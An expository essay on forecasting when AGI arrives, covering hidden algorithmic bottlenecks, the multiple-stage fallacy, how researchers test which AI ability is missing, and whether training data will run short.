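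Tsvi argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that computers do not contain by default, and that there is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them. He concludes that forecasters should be quite uncertain about the date, which means spreading their probability widely. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he suggested a model in which the missing insights arrive one after another, each after an exponentially distributed wait. Because nobody knows how many insights are missing, the forecaster mixes the forecasts for different numbers of them.

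Suppose each missing insight takes five years to find on average. If only one is missing, the chance of finding it within five years is 63%. If four are missing and researchers have to find them one after another, the chance of finding all four in that time is 2%. A forecaster who thinks these two cases are equally likely would put the chance of having every missing insight at about 33% within five years and 77% within twenty.

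The essay also argues that the lack of a visible obstacle does not show that AGI is close. Nothing may prevent a bridge from holding weight, but somebody still has to know how to build one. The essay allows for exceptions when people can draw on a large store of things that already work. Animal breeders succeed without understanding genetics, and an engineer who has designed many similar devices can assume that the next one will work unless she sees a problem. Nobody has such a store for AGI.

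Demski first replied that AI research is like whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. Researchers can deal with each obstacle as it appears, so they do not need a theory that covers them all in advance. That is a good reason to expect eventual success but a weaker reason to expect it soon, since each obstacle takes time. He therefore added that AI only has to become good enough at AI research to help remove the remaining obstacles.

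He also said that AI companies had changed their methods substantially twice, with the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and with reasoning models in 2024. Tsvi doubted that the important ideas would come much faster if researchers had more spare time. He thinks most people never have one. Demski answered that fields differ, and that it is easy to make progress in AI because researchers can try an idea and see whether it works.

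Demski and Tsvi also disagreed about whether fast progress is evidence against a hidden blocker. Suppose a year of fast progress is 80% likely if there is no hidden blocker and 40% likely if there is one. After such a year, the chance of a blocker falls from 30% to about 18%, and the 45% forecast rises to 51%. But if a hidden blocker would not slow visible progress at all, a fast year is no evidence. Tsvi leaned towards this second view. He thought that AI had advanced by absorbing a stock of human knowledge, and that benchmarks mostly contain short, easily scored tasks, which reveal little about general intelligence. Demski worried that the claim that AI lacks "creativity" could never be disproved if people kept redefining the word as whatever AI could not yet do.

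Tsvi did offer some predictions. Over the next few years, he wrote, language models would probably not

- invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians,
- do insightful science on their own, or
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the second prediction. They are weaker evidence against the first, because a proof can settle an old question without giving mathematicians a concept they go on to use. His argument is about hidden blockers, so one failed prediction does not refute it, but it should lower the odds he gives to a blocker of that kind.

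Demski's own forecast gave superintelligence a high chance of arriving before 2030 and a much lower chance per year afterwards. Tsvi asked why the yearly chance should fall when it could just as well stay the same. Demski's main reason was that spending on computing clusters could not keep growing at the same rate beyond 2030 without something extraordinary, and might struggle to do so after 2028.

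Doubt about the bottleneck would produce some of the same shape even without a limit on spending. Suppose the yearly chance of superintelligence is 30% if current methods are enough and 2% if they are not, and a forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her chance for the first year is 16%. After five years with no superintelligence, she thinks current methods are probably not enough, and her chance for the sixth year is about 6%.

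By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 to about 30%. He thought it would take either one or two more big changes in training, or enough progress from larger training runs alone before the money ran out. He had earlier put the chance for larger runs alone at no more than 10%. If the two routes are independent, the chance for changes in training must be at least 22% to reach his total, and that route depends on ideas that researchers did not yet have.

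### Multiplying too many conditions

The opposite mistake is to list so many conditions that almost nothing could satisfy them all. The best-known example in this debate dates from 2023, when Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. By this they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They were explicit that an expensive superhuman system would not qualify. They chose ten conditions and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true:

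| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
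| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%, but they admitted that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. Ten conditions at 80% each give a product of 11%, and even ten at 90% give 35%.

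Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

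There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The later probabilities are hard to estimate because each must assume that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose there are five conditions, each 50% likely when judged alone. Multiplying gives about 3%. But suppose all five depend on one underlying fact, such as whether AI can do most AI research, which is itself 50% likely. If AI can, each condition has a 90% chance, and if it cannot, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all five is then about 30%. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and few people raise their estimates that steeply when they are only imagining that the earlier conditions have been met.

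Arbital lists other ways to go wrong. People overlook alternative routes that skip a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list. The entry quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should use the method at all. That seems too strong, since a forecaster who believes that three abilities are all necessary has to combine their odds somehow. A list of routes can mislead just as badly by making an outcome look likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

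Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that they had avoided both dangers. They said they had kept the conditions general enough to cover many routes and had adjusted their estimates for a world already on course for AGI, assuming, for instance, that it would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Critics were not convinced. One compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average as 1 in 32, as if every number had to be above average. The real chance is about one half, because a high number can offset a low one. Sanders rejected the comparison, saying that the probabilities he and Allyn-Feuer used were conditional.

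He conceded that the second condition depended heavily on when the first was met. If the algorithms arrived in 2038, AGI would have only a few years left to learn nearly every human job, while an early arrival would make the learning step easy. A single figure of 40% doesn't show this dependence. The conditions about derailment have a similar problem, because a world that has already expanded chip production massively has probably avoided a war over Taiwan.

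Three and a half years later, none of the ten conditions has been settled, but events bear on several of them. AI has become much better at software and mathematics, which favours the first condition, although Genewein and colleagues still see weaknesses in continual learning and planning. The third condition required software and hardware together to become about 100,000 times more efficient. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply a combined improvement of 4.5 times a year, which would meet this condition in less than eight years, around 2031. Hardware alone would take about 28 years, so the condition depends almost entirely on whether algorithms keep improving. The trend also covers only work that AI can already do.

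None of the five kinds of derailment has stopped progress so far. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, this raises the chance of avoiding all five only from 38% to 44%. The 2026 calls for a slowdown show that deliberate delay is still possible. Robots, learning speed and the mass production of chips and power remain largely untested at the scale the forecast requires.

If a reader raises the first condition to 90% and the third to 60%, uses the 44%, and leaves learning, robots and chip production unchanged, the probability is still only 2.6%. If the reader also thinks that AI able to do research would speed up those three, and puts each at 90%, the probability rises to 17%. The ten conditions are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how far the reader thinks success in AI research would carry over to the rest.

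## How researchers try to tell which ability is missing

Researchers look for the bottleneck by scoring abilities separately, changing one feature of a task while keeping the rest the same, supplying the ability they think is missing, and asking the people who build the systems. Any of these methods can point to the wrong ability.

### Scoring abilities one at a time

*A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over a century by studying which test results tend to go together. It adapts its tests from ones psychologists give to people. To test memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask the AI to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 represents the level of a well-educated adult.

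| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information while using it) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recall without invention) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
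| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning improved the most between the two models, while storage, retrieval and speed did not change. An ability that has stayed at zero has no trend to extend, so the researcher chrhenning concludes in *Continual Learning* that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full set for 2026 models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed early that year that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran in software that let it work as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100%, and also that 100% would be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes its own list of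 ten faculties, which it would test with tasks held back from the models to produce a profile of their strengths and weaknesses.

Any total score depends on how the abilities are weighted, a choice that a profile avoids. GPT-5 would score 44 if memory storage counted for 30 of the 100 points and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, but 63 if storage counted for nothing. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable and recommends publishing the profile beside the total, since a system could score 90% and still have crippling amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, the scorer decides how to treat memory and how to combine the scores.

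*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the combining rule matters. It uses the ten scores from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 58% overall. The geometric mean of those scores, which multiplies them instead of adding them, is 16%, and the harmonic mean (the r = −1 rule) is zero. Fourati's own measure averages across all the rules between the harmonic mean and the ordinary mean, and gives 24%.

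The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he picks. With 1% in place of the zero, the same scores would give 39%. In a more useful simulation, he raised memory storage to 30% and left the other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rose only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rose from 16% to about 55%. Whether memory looks like the binding bottleneck therefore depends on which averaging rule the scorer chose before testing anything.

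Fourati supported his measure by pointing out that 24% was close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which its best version scored about 18%. But by the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on those puzzles, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, and nobody has shown a similar jump in memory storage.

Tests on which AI reaches the maximum score cause a second problem for anyone forecasting superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the proofs that AI produced in 2026 would not raise the score. A scale that ends at the level of a well-educated adult can identify abilities that fall short of that level, but every ability beyond it gets full marks, including any that might hold back a superintelligence.

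### Changing one thing at a time

A model that fails a visual puzzle may have missed the rule or misread the picture. *AIs ranked by IQ* describes an early attempt to tell which. In 2024 a tester described the 35 picture puzzles of Mensa Norway's IQ test in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could have drawn them. GPT-4 had done too badly on the pictures to get an IQ score, but it averaged 13 correct answers on the written version. Khoja and Hiscott report a similar result for 2025 models on Raven's Progressive Matrices, another picture-based IQ test. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text, which put them ahead of most people.

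The rule behind each puzzle was the same in both versions, so the models' ability to find rules cannot explain the whole gap. But a written description also solves part of the puzzle, sometimes a large part, because whoever writes it decides which shapes count as objects and which details to mention.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using images both times. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini looked at two versions of the same grids, one with the occupied cells marked by text characters and the other with them marked by filled squares. With squares, their scores on a measure that penalises both missed cells and false ones fell by 34 to 54 points. The paper's explanation is that the models recognise text inside images and have much weaker vision for anything else. According to *VisRes Bench* (2025), blurry images do not explain gaps of this kind, because models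 reasoned well from text and badly from pictures at every resolution tested.

The best-known experiment of this type uses ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, the blogger anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column (*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*). The logic stayed the same, but the model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. In the original puzzles, people find large grids no harder than small ones.

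Chance explains a little of that drop. o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test, but it solved only those 39 on a second try, with nothing changed. Losing about a third again would still have left about 27.

Khoja and Hiscott attribute the result to a failure of perception, not reasoning. That is plausible, but "perception" is an odd word for it, because o1-mini received each grid as rows of digits, not as a picture, so two cells that touch vertically could be dozens of tokens apart. An enlarged puzzle also requires four times as many digits in the answer, all in the right place. The experiment shows that the failure depends on size, but it does not separate trouble reading a long grid from trouble writing one, and anokas saw the later model o3 find the right idea and then produce a grid of the wrong dimensions.

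The gap between newer models' performance on text and on images has narrowed, though not everywhere. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026) presented written problems as images and did not use photographs of real scenes. Recent models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash scored an average of 2.5 points lower with images than with text on a set of mathematics problems, and 7.5 points lower on graduate-level science questions. The gap has almost gone on the Mensa Norway test, if Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* is right that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 135 from the pictures, not far below its score from text. But that test is old and public, so its puzzles may have been in the models' training data.

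Models do worse on puzzles they are less likely to have seen before. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) presents 1,391 visual puzzles, many of them new. On the abstract ones, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9%, Claude Opus 5 47.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 41.3%, while people averaged 90.3%.

To find the cause of models' errors, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked models to describe each of 209 puzzles before solving it, and a second model checked the descriptions against verified ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still got 9% and 12% of the puzzles wrong when their descriptions were correct, which looks like a remaining weakness in reasoning. But the published percentages also imply that Claude Opus 5 solved about 27 of the 30 puzzles it had described badly, almost the same success rate as on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, so for these two models the quality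 of the description did not predict whether the answer would be right. They may see more than they write down, or the checker may be too strict. The researchers warn that a written description does not directly show what a model perceives.

The 209 puzzles also include only those that people could describe in words without giving away the rule, which excluded puzzles about rotating figures and three-dimensional shapes. The diagnosis therefore does not cover abstract three-dimensional puzzles, the type on which the three newest models did worst, with an average of 35%.

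### Supplying what is missing

A relief test gives a model outside help with an ability it may lack, to see whether its results improve. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using ACRE, a set of puzzles about working out which objects make a board light up. One model described each image separately, so that the descriptions could not include clues about the rule, and a model then reasoned from the descriptions.

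| Who describes the images | Who reasons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, in a single step | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o, in a single step | GPT-4o | 93% |

LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, could already do most of the reasoning. Better visual perception closed about 85% of the gap between it and GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the finding supports the method well but is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

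The same experiments show how one missing ability can hide another. Wang and colleagues read samples of the failed attempts and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. With LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, 25 of 32 failures were errors of perception. With GPT-4o's descriptions, there were only nine failures, all errors of reasoning. On a different set of puzzles, Bongard-LOGO, descriptions removed 19 errors of perception but yielded only 11 more correct answers, because errors of reasoning rose from 6 to 14. The model had misread some puzzles that it could not have solved anyway, so counting only the earliest error understates its problems with reasoning.

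Relief tests can mislead when more than one ability is weak. A hypothetical system might have ten equally important abilities, eight at 10 and two at 1. If the weakest ability sets the score, the system scores 1. Raising either weak ability to 10 leaves the score at 1, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, even though raising both would bring the score to 10. With r = −1, the error is smaller because the score rises from 3.6 to 5.3 after the first repair and to 10 after the second. A failed relief test is therefore poor evidence that an ability is unimportant, and a small gain from one repair may be followed by a large gain from the next.

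Successful tests can also mislead because it is hard to give a model only the ability being tested. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave o3 a tool for cropping, zooming and rotating images. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 92% on rotation puzzles with photograph-like images, and from 49% to 96% on three-dimensional ones. But the tool also let o3 run code and spend more computation on each puzzle, so the gain might have little to do with seeing better. Their other test, which gave models verified descriptions of the images, is easier to interpret. The descriptions raised LLaVA-1.6's score by up to 42 points, and that of GPT-4o, which already described the images well, by no more than 6.

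Researchers have to guess which ability is missing before they can supply it, and reading a model's failures one by one can narrow the guess. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a winning strategy for each of a set of unfamiliar games. Coding agents then compared the models' recorded reasoning with these strategies, and a person checked the findings. The games make up the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which the leading models at first scored about 1%.

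ARC-AGI-3 provided a relief test in 2026. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which improved its memory. This suggests that most of the remaining failures came from limited memory rather than an inability to work out the games. The inference holds only to the extent that memory was the main difference between the two setups.

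The kind of memory the harness supplied also matters. Forrester adds that Astra's ability to teach itself lasts for one session. *A Definition of AGI* would call the improvement a "capability contortion", as it does the use of long context windows. It also applies the term to search tools, which let a model look up facts it cannot recall reliably. Search can't supply what the model should have learned from its own experience with a user, because nobody has written that down.

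A workaround gives the same results as the real ability until the task becomes too demanding for the workaround. Researchers can therefore tell them apart by lengthening the task from one session to a week, then to months, and seeing where performance drops. The difficulty of telling them apart also makes the memory storage score hard to update. An examiner who counts notes kept by the harness would probably score a 2026 model well above zero, while one who requires the network itself to have learned might still give it zero.

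### Asking the people who build the systems

Leading researchers have seen more failures than any outside tester, and many have said publicly what they think is missing. Khoja and Hiscott collected several of these statements from 2025.

| Date | Who | Named as missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI co-founder | Reliability, as the likeliest reason if AI disappointed economically, which he did not expect |
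| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind co-founder | Reasoning, planning in nested steps, long-term memory, inventing hypotheses |
| August 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Learning after training, with many ideas close to existing ones for supplying it |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | Continual learning, skill with images and other media, using a computer |
| 2025 | Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks | An understanding of how the physical world behaves |
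| November 2025 | Sutskever | Generalising from experience as well as people do |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, long-term planning |
| February 2026 | Hassabis | Consistency, continual learning, long-term planning, creativity |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Original thought |

Hassabis, Amodei and Karpathy all named some form of continual learning as a missing ability. Their agreement is some evidence, but they read the same papers and watch the same models fail, so it is not three independent findings. Yet Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, while Amodei had said in 2024 that something like it might come as early as 2026. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needed one or two more big innovations. He rejected LeCun's view that language models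 are a dead end, and expected them to be at least a key component. Most of the disagreement about dates is over how hard the missing ability will be to develop.

Hassabis's record shows how loosely a list of missing abilities can be connected to a forecast for AGI. In January 2025 his list included reasoning, and he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. A year later plain reasoning was off the list and long-term planning remained, yet at a summit in India in February 2026 he said five to eight years, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). By October he was saying two to three years, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, which draws on an interview with The Wall Street Journal. (程 gives the estimate from early 2026 as three to five years, which does not match Observer's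 figure.) METR's investigators found at Anthropic that even inside access does not guarantee a stable answer.

Originality is the item that has stayed on Hassabis's list in some form since 2025. He said in India that finding the right question was much harder than solving a conjecture (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). The proofs of 2026 therefore do not settle the matter for him, because people had posed most of those problems. He has proposed giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and testing whether it can reach Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, without hints.

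If a model trained only on text from before 1901 succeeded, the result would be hard to explain away, provided that nothing written later had leaked into the training data. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the model would have only a small fraction of the data used to train today's models and might fail for that reason alone, however original it was.

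## Data as the possible bottleneck

Some researchers think AI models are heading for a shortage of training data, because developers have already used much of the good text online. The shortage would be milder than that of a model trained only on text from before 1901, which would have far too little to learn from. If data is the bottleneck, extra chips will help little until someone finds or makes more data.

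### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of shortage in an essay on data and the intelligence explosion.

| What is short | Meaning | Example of what would help |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of what developers already have | More encyclopedia articles |
| Quality | The same skills, demonstrated better | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
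| Coverage | Skills that the existing data does not show | Records of how people operate factory machines |

Collecting more of the web mainly adds to the quantity of training data. The web has many finished spreadsheets, for example, but few records of people building them. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models that its AI could learn from.

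### The forecast that human text would run out

The best-known forecast of a data shortage is *Will we run out of data?* (2024), in which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the stock of public human text with the amount developers would want if their datasets kept growing at the same rate. They estimated the size of the web, discounted low-quality text, and allowed for models reading the same text several times. They put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

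The date when training data runs out depends less on the size of the web than one might expect. Meta trained Llama 3, released in early 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year from there, they will reach the assumed stock of 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. A stock ten times larger would delay that date by only two and a half years, while a pause in dataset growth would delay it for as long as the pause lasted.

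*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Many people took this as a sign that scaling had stopped working. The article offers two other explanations. First, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a training run that continued the old trend would have occupied around half of them for three months. Second, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability, so a giant run was a poor use of the chips.

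Data may still have played some part. Forethought thinks that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good internet text, and that RL made up the difference.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much earlier progress had depended on data. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Data accounts for roughly two thirds of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

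This matters for forecasts that extend the growth of effective compute, because some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may come from better data. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were starting from the whole web and training classifiers to pick the most useful pages. They can't keep improving their data this way indefinitely from a fixed web.

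However, the experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, about a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ run. Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for big models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. They did not test synthetic (AI-generated) data, and they have no particular reason to expect progress to stall.

### Pretraining sped up in 2026

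Villalobos's window opened in 2026, and pretraining progress accelerated that year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's published record for METR. Loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

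The change in rate greatly affects the dates. A fall from 0.76 (the level of OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs) to between 0.68 and 0.70, where it expects further abilities, would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

So a shortage of text did not stop pretraining at the predicted time. Both OpenAI and Microsoft have moved past OpenAI's 2025 level. Thezvi reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test data, clearly better than GPT-4.5's 0.876 (lower is better).

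The record does not show that text is plentiful, though. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. It does not say how much came from new data and how much from better use of old data. If better learning methods account for most of the acceleration, developers may have found a way to make progress with a limited stock of text. If new data accounts for most of it, further progress depends on how long they can keep producing more.

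The test data is also all code, which AI can produce in bulk more easily than other material because software can run it to check whether it works. A model could get much better at predicting code without learning anything about factory machines, so we can learn little about coverage from the record.

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from RL. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses a broad capability index built on one from Epoch AI.

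| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 was much more capable. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose while loss hardly changed.

The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell suddenly but METR, according to Techkoll, found no matching break in two general capability indexes. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly moves. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct because its loss had already been falling in the years before. A forecaster therefore has to ask separately whether developers are running out of text for pretraining and of material for RL.

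### How developers make new data

In RL, a model generates its own training examples by making attempts that are scored. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way, because the rules of chess make it possible to score an unlimited number of games. The environments companies now build for language models work like video games, with a set of possible actions and points for good outcomes.

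Mathematics and programming suit this approach because it is usually easier to check an answer than to find one. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI can write many mathematics problems, keep the answers that pass a check and use them to train later models.

Search at run time can raise the quality of such data. If a checker picks out the one correct answer among many attempts, the next model can train on it and may learn to produce in one try what the earlier model rarely produced. Letting a model think for longer can improve the data in much the same way.

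Without a checker, training on model-generated text can go badly wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the cycle. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

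When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case the successor cannot learn it.

That experiment replaced the human text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added synthetic data to it, and the models did not collapse. Forethought notes that mixtures with some human data often beat purely synthetic data. A checker also helps because its verdict gives the next model information that the earlier one did not have.

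Building the checkers and environments takes skilled people. The newsletter Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. He told Transformer that a limited number of top experts in these attacks are available to hire, and that companies that rush will "just produce slop".

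Training in one set of environments may also do little for tasks outside it. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and it was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures of ability that showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL has not focused on such conditions.

### Long tasks have few examples

The data shortage may be worst for work that takes months, because people publish the results of long projects but rarely the process. A scientific paper leaves out most of the failed experiments, abandoned drafts and reasons for changing course, so a model trained on papers gets little information about how to do the work.

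A fixed amount of data also contains fewer examples when each one is long. If a record of a six-month project takes a million tokens, a trillion tokens hold a million projects, compared with a billion web pages of a thousand tokens each. Synthetic data is a poor substitute, since a model that can't manage a six-month project can't write a reliable record of one. In RL, a score that arrives only at the end does not show which of thousands of steps went wrong. If all of this is right, companies will have to collect long examples by hand, and forecasts that AI will automate its own research within a couple of years are too early.

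So far, though, AI has handled longer tasks without any obvious pause. Lee lists METR's estimates of the time horizon.

| Model | Released | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold increase in under three years. If every new length needed its own large stock of examples, growth should have slowed as the tasks got longer. Models may instead learn to chain skills from shorter tasks. Companies can also reward intermediate steps, which Forethought thinks could give a big one-time increase in the data from each long task.

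These results come from neat, checkable tasks, which are also the easiest to make training data for. Naam finds that on real research inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. The argument is therefore still persuasive for long, messy projects whose individual steps nobody can score.

### Forethought's reply

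Forethought expects three phases. First, companies scale up until AI matches people at AI research. Then a software intelligence explosion takes place inside data centres. Finally, AI spreads through the economy and learns specific jobs.

Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. Code is abundant, but there are far fewer examples of good research judgement. If RL keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

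Its main answer to worries about the later phases is that AI researchers would invent a better learning algorithm. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, so it is possible to learn from far less data. An AI with human sample efficiency would learn as much as a person from each bit of experience, so it would need only the examples that a human apprentice gets. For many jobs, these examples would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

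Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory, even if the networks it trained on those tasks could not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm can train another network to play it. Similarly, human learning evolved on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Forethought is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, but it expects some combination of better training, learning within the context window, synthetic data and new methods to match it.

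This covers the economy after an explosion, but the explosion itself also needs data. Forethought points out that forecasts of an explosion don't assume ever larger datasets, because they extend a trend of getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in many experiments. But Patel and Han's result suggests that much of the efficiency trend came from better data. Forethought finds this plausible, so it takes data quality more seriously than quantity as a possible bottleneck.

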